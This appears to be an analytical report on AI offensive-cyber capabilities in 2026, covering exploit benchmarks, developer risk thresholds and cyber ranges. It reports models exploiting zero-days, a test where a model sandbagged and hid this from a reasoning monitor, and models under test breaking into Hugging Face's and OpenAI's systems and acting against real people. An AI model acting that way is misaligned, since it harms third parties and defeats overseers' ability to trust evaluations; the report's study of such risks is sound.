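| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | not tested | not tested | 0 |

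Reaching ExploitBench's top tier still falls short of controlling a computer. In a browser, it means taking over one tab, and Chrome confines each tab in an additional sandbox that the benchmark does not include.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has gone further than this, exploiting zero-days in current software with all defences enabled. It built exploits for every major browser. The researchers worked with the model to turn one of these into a web page that gives an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two, three or four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. These are the strongest claims in the April material and the hardest to check, because most of the flaws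 had no fix yet.

Outsiders can check one of these flaws, a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another free operating system. It gave anyone on the internet full control of a server that shared files in a particular way, and the model found and exploited it without help. FreeBSD's protections happened not to cover that piece of code. On the Linux kernel, where protections did apply, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the internet, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. An outside tester also put an early version of the model in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and the model found no new way out.

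GPT-5.6-Cyber's most important find was a pair of unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that, used together, corrupt memory and escape V8's own sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which fixed the more serious one as CVE-2026-15903. An attacker would still have needed a way through Chrome's outer sandbox. But nearly every public model in ExploitBench failed to escape the V8 sandbox, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did so with flaws it had found itself.

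OpenAI reports that its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym and on a test of finding serious zero-days, but did worse on two other tests. One requires a thorough report on flaws in a body of code, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to the specialised model's tendency to write short reports. The other is ExploitBench, where the general model scored higher within the usual 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. The models differed most in which requests they carried out. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, while GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5%.

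So a general model can have most of the skill while refusing to use it. Carlini and colleagues' account of Mythos Preview fits this. They write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Any developer whose models get better at programming should therefore expect them to get better at writing exploits too, even if that isn't its aim.

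### Could a smaller model do the same?

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s*. He was replying to a post from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws and so competes with Anthropic's project.

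AISLE's evidence comes from Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of FreeBSD code that contained the 17-year-old flaw, and all eight found it. One of them, an open-weight model, costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked it out completely, and another worked out most of it.

Fort had already done part of the work for the models, though, by picking out the right few lines from a huge body of code, and his OpenBSD question hinted at where the flaw was. When he showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three reported a flaw in it every time and only one never did. A model that reports flaws even in repaired code may flag the original without having recognized what was wrong with it.

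Others then tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with less help and got conflicting results. For *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which makes code scanners, ran five public models eight times each, telling them only to find the vulnerability in the relevant file. None identified either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* had more success after giving GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 the code in sections. At least one of the two models found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and a third in Botan, a cryptography library, but neither got more than a partial result on two other examples.

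AISLE's *System Over Model* addresses the complaint about hand-picked code. The company's scanner used very small models to search whole codebases, and it repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent researcher's rerun of the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The scanner reported the flaw again, but among so many false alarms that it was hard to pick out.

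These results are compatible. A small model can recognise many serious flaws if somebody builds a good scaffold, runs it several times and sorts through the output. Mythos Preview needs much less of this help, but it isn't reliably the best at finding flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an August test on one type of web flaw, ranked it 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. Semgrep cautions that Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once and that a different method graded its answers. On finding flaws, the evidence supports much of LeCun's argument.

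Fort offers very little evidence on exploits. He asked his models only to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and he accepts that Mythos Preview stands apart in the inventive part of building exploits. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies this as the model's biggest advance. In ExploitBench's main test, GLM-5.1 gained control inside V8's sandbox on 3 of 41 flaws and Kimi K2.6 on none. An older model can go further with an expert's help, and one research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw under human guidance, but most attackers don't have an expert to help them.

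AISLE's tests are a reason to worry more, though people often cite them as reassurance. If small models can do what Mythos Preview does, then Anthropic exaggerated how much of an advance it was, but attackers already have the ability, because several of those small models are open-weight. For finding flaws, this is roughly the case, at least for attackers willing to build the scaffold and sift the results. That supports the letter's unstated premise that attackers can get hold of good enough models.

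Few models could build exploits against modern defences in the spring of 2026, and the letter's timeline depends partly on how long that lasts. In April Anthropic expected a rival to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. Within weeks GPT-5.5 had come close to it in AISI's tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Those tests did not include ExploitBench, where the gap was wide. On 22 May Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within six to 12 months, which would be late November 2026 at the earliest, three months after the letter.

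## How developers rated the cyber risk of their models

Developers set risk thresholds in advance and compare their models against them, because test scores alone don't show whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical, and states what the company must do when a model reaches each one.

OpenAI rates a model **High** if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (decently protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. At this level, OpenAI is concerned about more of the kinds of attacks that already happen. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model.

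A model is **Critical** if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI is concerned about attacks with no precedent and requires safeguards during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

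Both thresholds are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that closed one hospital for a week would fall far short of that. A model could therefore endanger the places named in the letter without reaching either threshold.

### A model that is High but not Critical

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol falls between the two thresholds. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, Sol solved 96.7% of a set of capture-the-flag exercises that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model usually failed them. The outside tester Irregular also gave Sol 197 goals to achieve on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Sol achieved 19. In one case it found a zero-day in a widely used database that let people with read-only access change and delete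 data. Automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws in this way is enough for a High rating.

To test whether Sol reached the Critical level, OpenAI had it attack well-protected software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found memory errors and sometimes got from a crash to partial control, once using a flaw with which GPT-5.5 had got no further than a crash. But it never completed a working chain of exploits. OpenAI found that Sol had plenty of leads but was poor at choosing which to pursue further. The company concluded that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, and kept its rating below Critical.

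The boundary depends heavily on the words "many" and "hardened". Sol had already exploited zero-days in real products, so it had part of the Critical ability against easier targets. The definition does not quantify "many", which gives OpenAI a good deal of discretion over when a model counts as Critical. A model below the Critical threshold can still do damage. In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without the involvement of Astra, the model OpenAI later rated Critical.

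### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Treated a release, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time |
| 5 March | Did the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model |
| 9 July | Rated the three GPT-5.6 models High but below Critical |
| 7 August | Said it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra, an unreleased model |
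| 27 August | Published the open letter |
| 1 September | Judged that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with added safeguards |

The February decision was a precaution: when OpenAI "treats" a model as High, it applies the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needs them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI had said the previous December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI had done something similar with biological risk, issuing a warning in June 2025 and releasing a model rated High a month later. In all three cases, including Astra's, the warning that a model might reach a level came between a few weeks and about two months before the rating.

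OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of test results, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing down one of its models over cyber concerns.

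The prospect of a Critical rating delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, describes a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident, followed by smaller-scale work under tighter controls. This was less than the halt that the framework prescribes, although OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical. OpenAI held back one large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, the day after the letter. On 1 September, it announced the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

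### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for known V8 flaws, by running its own code on all 41 tasks with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview, the best model on the test in the spring, had done so on 18 tasks with three attempts at each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that Astra's score may be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another known flaw it remembered.

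OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These results are more convincing than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the flaws.

Two other tests come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system kernel using previously unknown flaws. Experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 agents. After 29 hours it had a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox, but the experts then found that the test build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took 12 more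 hours to adapt the exploit to the public version. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours. In OpenAI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had not completed any exploit chain of this kind.

Irregular's results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* are less clear-cut. Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular writes that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra exploited a common browser in the tests, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

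OpenAI and Irregular may have got different results because OpenAI let dozens of agents work on a single target for more than a day, or because they define "hardened" differently. Either way, the claim that Astra can do this to "many" hardened systems relies mainly on OpenAI's own tests. The system card describes two complete successes against hardened targets, neither of which was the kind of industrial equipment that runs a water plant. There is strong evidence that Astra is far better than Sol, but weaker evidence that it meets the full wording of the threshold.

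### What OpenAI restricted at release

OpenAI released Astra to the public without its most advanced cyber abilities. Its filters stop anyone outside its programme for vetted users from running large-scale automated searches for flaws or creating exploits that chain several flaws together. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Other vetted defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, a form of access with looser limits.

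With the default settings, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks on an organisation's systems, the figure rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra completes only 3.5% of OpenAI's set of advanced cyber requests, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out nearly all of them.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist **jailbreaks**, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Without any other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers that can interrupt an answer as the model writes it, have to catch the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also keep defenders from doing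 some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

### Anthropic and Google

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of this industry body, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It adds that thresholds for these threats can be difficult to set and evaluate. The three companies have taken quite different approaches.

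Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no cyber threshold. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offensive cyber is not among the policy's four threat models and gets no formal rating, yet accounts for more of the changes in that month's risk report than any other topic. One reason for the changes was an AISI test in which Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual safeguards, engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing incidents in cyber evaluations.

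Anthropic publishes test results and decides who gets access to a model, rather than giving the model a cyber rating. For Mythos Preview, it sorted requests by how much harm they could do, according to hugobowne. It classed writing exploits as "high risk dual use" and detecting flaws as "dual use". Anthropic planned to block most high-risk requests in future public models. In June, Anthropic says, it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has cyber and biology safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is for a small number of trusted partners. By 14 August, Anthropic also had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

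Anthropic's policy also restricts it less than OpenAI's policy restricts OpenAI. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outpaced its controls, but Axios reports that it withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The policy therefore does not require Anthropic to pause solely because a new model has strong cyber skills.

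Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a formal threshold called a "Critical Capability Level", which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody had added protections. A lower "alert threshold" is designed to warn Google that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

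Google can still release a model that reaches its critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider whether equally capable models with few protections are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

The companies' labels do not show which model is more dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered a formal alert at Google but scored far lower on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview, which had no formal cyber rating.

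### How much a rating proves

Each rating is the developer's own judgement. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, senior leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* faults it for limited outside accountability. Outside testers can check some results, as Irregular did, but they do not assign the rating.

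The February rating is weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, because OpenAI may treat a model as High before it has proof. The Astra rating is stronger evidence, since OpenAI wrote that the model "meets" the threshold and described exploits the model had built.

Ratings can also be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound, because better tools or longer runs might bring out more ability. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that any model has underperformed to get a lower rating. But it does make a finding that a model is below a threshold harder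 to trust than a finding that it has crossed one.

A Critical rating describes what an attacker could gain by stealing the model, defeating its safeguards or building an equivalent. The likelihood of each depends on security and access, which the rating does not measure. The rating also does not describe what a subscriber can do. The Astra exploit results that OpenAI published on 1 September came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, and the default version refuses most such work.

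### What OpenAI knew on 27 August

OpenAI announced on 7 August, three weeks before it published the letter on 27 August, that Astra might be Critical. It announced the firmer conclusion five days after the letter, with a weekend in between, so it probably had much of the evidence when the letter came out. But it has not published dates for the browser and operating-system tests, and it is not known whether it had already settled on the rating by then.

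The forecast was therefore supported by more than a trend in public benchmarks. OpenAI had an unreleased model whose strong performance had delayed its development, and Anthropic, another signatory, had one more capable than Mythos 5. Both are good evidence that AI models were getting better at cyberattacks.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about when attackers would have such models, or what attackers would do with them. If open-weight models stay six to eight months behind the leading companies' models, as CyberScoop reported in June, they would match Astra between March and May 2027. That would fit the letter's phrase "in the coming months", but the attacks could come later.

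In July, OpenAI argued that defenders had a window of opportunity because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and warned that this window might narrow as models improved. Less than two months later, it announced that Astra could build working exploits against hardened software. By then, defenders' lead depended less on the best models being weak at attacks and more on OpenAI's ability to control who used them.

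## Whether a model can carry out a whole attack

An exploit gets an attacker into one program or one machine. To steal a company's files or stop its pumps, an intruder usually has to work through many machines, most of them unfamiliar at the start. The intruder has to find the right systems, get the credentials to reach them, and finish before anyone notices. The signatories' forecast of more "sophisticated" attacks depends partly on whether AI models can carry out all these steps, which a high score on single exploits doesn't show.

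Completing a whole attack is difficult partly because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. It falls to about 3% if each step works 90% of the time, and rises to about 72% if each works 99% of the time. In a real attack, a failed step doesn't necessarily end the attempt, because the intruder can try again or look for another way in.

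In another respect they are harder, because nobody gives the intruder a list of the steps. The intruder has to decide which machine is worth the effort, recognise a dead end, and remember a password found ten hours earlier when it becomes useful. GPT-5.6 Sol lacked this kind of judgement in OpenAI's July tests.

Capture-the-flag puzzles leave most of this out. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their limited complexity and lack of realism among the reasons AISI started building its own simulated networks. The best models can also solve most of the hardest puzzles. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles, which no model had solved before April 2025.

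### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The model has to complete 32 steps to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a model that never finishes still gets credit for how far it went. The model works alone with standard security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. That is far more text than it can hold in its working memory, so the software around it condenses the record of earlier work as the attack goes on.

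**Cooling Tower** simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It is more relevant than the other range to the letter's warning about water plants.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
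| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts in April. It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts, so the seven failures ended after about 18 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

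Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6. If the newer version of Mythos Preview really was better, it may have improved only slightly at each step. In the simple calculation above, raising the success rate at each step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% raises the share of completed attacks from three in ten to six in ten.

The newer version also came without a new product name. AISI says its estimates of frontier models' abilities can change noticeably with later versions of the same model, so anyone who follows progress only through product launches will miss some of it.

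Mythos Preview's failure at Cooling Tower in April was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. It completed the range three times in May, which is better evidence that a model can attack simulated OT. But AISI deliberately built a weak route into both ranges, and a real plant may not have one.

By the time of the letter, there was little doubt that a model could carry out a whole attack on a poorly protected company network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) concludes that autonomous end-to-end intrusion against such networks is "no longer confined to a small set of closed models".

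### How time horizons measure progress

A range shows whether a model can get through one particular network. To track progress over time, AISI estimates each model's **time horizon**, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, a research non-profit, uses the same approach for software engineering.

AISI gives the model a set of self-contained tasks in which it must find and exploit a weakness. Each task has a length, measured in the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then uses the model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. This does not mean the model can do everything an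 expert can do in 16 minutes. Models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that take people hours.

Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how fast they double. It first estimated a doubling time of eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives for performance in some areas, and later 4.7 months. Horizons grow by a factor of about 2.8 per year at the earlier rate (2^(12/8)) and about 5.9 at the later one (2^(12/4.7)).

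Over six months, which is a fair reading of the letter's "coming months", the same estimates give growth of about 1.7-fold and 2.4-fold.

Peters (2025) measured a doubling time of about five months in June 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten professional security experts for comparison, later estimated 5.7 months for models released since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

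| Estimate | Skill | Doubling time in months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 | 4.3-fold |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | about 5 | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 | 5.9-fold |
| METR's data since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | Software | 4.2 | 7.2-fold |

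The recent figures are close together, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers all used much the same method on many of the same companies' models, so any fault in the method would affect all the figures.

The two studies agree much less on the horizons than on the growth rates. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes for a 50% success rate. Lyptus put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out the following winter, at roughly three hours. Those two numbers would imply a doubling every couple of months, much faster than either study found. The gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and test conditions, so a single horizon means little unless the reader knows which tasks it came from.

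### How far to trust the doubling times

AISI acknowledges weaknesses in its estimate. It caps the model at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit in its cyber ranges, which lowers the scores. It uses the cap because the newest models otherwise succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12, and few of the six have human timings. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the cap. AISI can tell that both models beat the earlier trend, but its tasks aren't long enough to measure by how much.

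The curve is also based on only a few models. AISI recalculated the doubling time leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release before Mythos Preview accounts for the acceleration.

The token budget can matter as much as the choice of model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the firm let it retry its failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of two million. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, though some of it may come simply from having a second try. Still, an attacker who can pay for more tokens could get results from an existing model that a cautious tester would expect only from its successor.

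AISI's measurements on cyber tasks put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above the previous trend, but AISI doesn't know whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends and not a sudden jump, but its example is about programming rather than cyber tasks. An early 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year turned out to be largely right.

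Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the next model, Mythos 5, as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks, which gives some support to the Forum's side.

The dispute matters less for whole attacks than it might seem, because steady progress on each step can look like a jump in the final result. In the 32-step example, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 19% to 52%. A defender might see no completed attacks for years and then many within months, even if the underlying trend stayed steady.

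### What the two ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier to attack than a real network, as AISI says in nearly everything it publishes about them. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for it, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

The initial break-in is probably the least important of these omissions, because a criminal who has already got in with a stolen password can hand the rest of the job to a model.

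The missing defenders matter more, because models make mistakes and have fewer chances to recover from them on a monitored network. A model in The Last Ones can fail at a login a thousand times and carry on, but a company's security team, if competent, might disconnect the machine after fifty failures. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the NCSC observed in March that the attack activity of the models then current tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

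Tests with some defences in place had begun to appear by the summer. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes protections on the machines under attack. In June the lab reported that models could make progress through company-like networks and sometimes get past those protections. But the models also missed less obvious ways in, did much better on some runs than others, struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs. The lab judged them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers".

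The American consultancy Booz Allen ran another test on a defended network. It scored how far each model got through seven stages, from looking around to full control of the network, both with and without login details (Booz Allen, 2026). It based the scores on network logs and intrusion sensors, which guards against exaggerated reports of success from the models. Only Anthropic's Mythos reached the final stage, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

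Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, and the article's headline suggests that this mattered a lot. A ranking of models without such software is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker can add it.

### Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences

The strongest test so far came three months after the letter, when AISI published the results of **Zero Energy** on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in, so any route the models took was one the designers had not intended.

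The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts may still fail sometimes. With a true success rate of 78%, it would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all twelve. Even a 78% rate would be a big change from the spring, when the best model finished an easier range in 6 of 10 attempts.

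*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are more informative than the time much of the press coverage used, which was the fastest attempt's 5 hours and 18 minutes. At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, would finish an attack by Saturday morning if it started when the office closed on Friday.

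Some reports also compare the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it. A useful comparison would need the time human attackers take on the same network.

AISI was more struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any of this in its earlier ranges. This behavior is more relevant to the letter's word "sophisticated" than the success rate is. Defenders can prepare for known methods, but they have a harder time with an attacker that does its own research on the network it has entered.

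*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The institute had already raised its forecasts several times that year.

The test still has serious limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was there to respond to alerts, so the test can't show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access while someone tried to remove them. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems found in most companies. This left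 less to search but also less to exploit, which could make an attack easier or harder.

A mistake in the set-up gave the models a further advantage by letting them reach more of the internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI regards them as having started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, it plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately.

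Despite the head start, the results strengthen the case for OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical, which until December had relied mainly on the company's own tests. AISI says Zero Energy supports one criterion, a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. "From start to finish" is generous, since the attack began with a foothold. But AISI has no model to sell, and it had more reason to want its range to withstand the attack.

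The NCSC quickly told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI quickly called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve on them.

### When models under test reached real systems

Simulations can't fully answer the objection that they are unrealistic, but by the time of the letter there was also evidence from an intrusion at a real company. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test of their cyber abilities. The models also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the break-ins were unintended and resulted from the models' attempts to solve the test.

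The first action that Hugging Face could recover dates from 9 July. The models entered its production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In its report, excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the models spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. It recovered roughly 17,600 actions from the whole episode, or about 160 an hour, day and night. Most of them failed, Fortune (2026) reports, but enough succeeded for the models to get into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

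Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly using basic methods.

AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These attempts don't appear to have achieved much. AISI found no resulting harm, and a developer refused malicious code that Mythos 5 had sent, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

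The Hugging Face case fills some of the gaps in the range results. Nobody had planted an attack route for the models or given them access to the company's network, and the systems belonged to a working business with its own alarms. Some of those alarms went off, but Hugging Face had not ranked them as serious enough, so nobody connected them during the intrusion, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The NCSC was probably right that models were noisy, since most of the 17,600 actions failed. But noise helps a defender only if someone is monitoring the alarms, and a hospital or a small water utility may have nobody doing that at the weekend.

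In other ways the case is weaker evidence than a range. AISI can count how often a model fails at The Last Ones, but nobody knows how many other companies the same models would have failed to breach. Hugging Face also contained the intrusion, and nobody has shown how the models would have fared against a team that noticed them on the first day.

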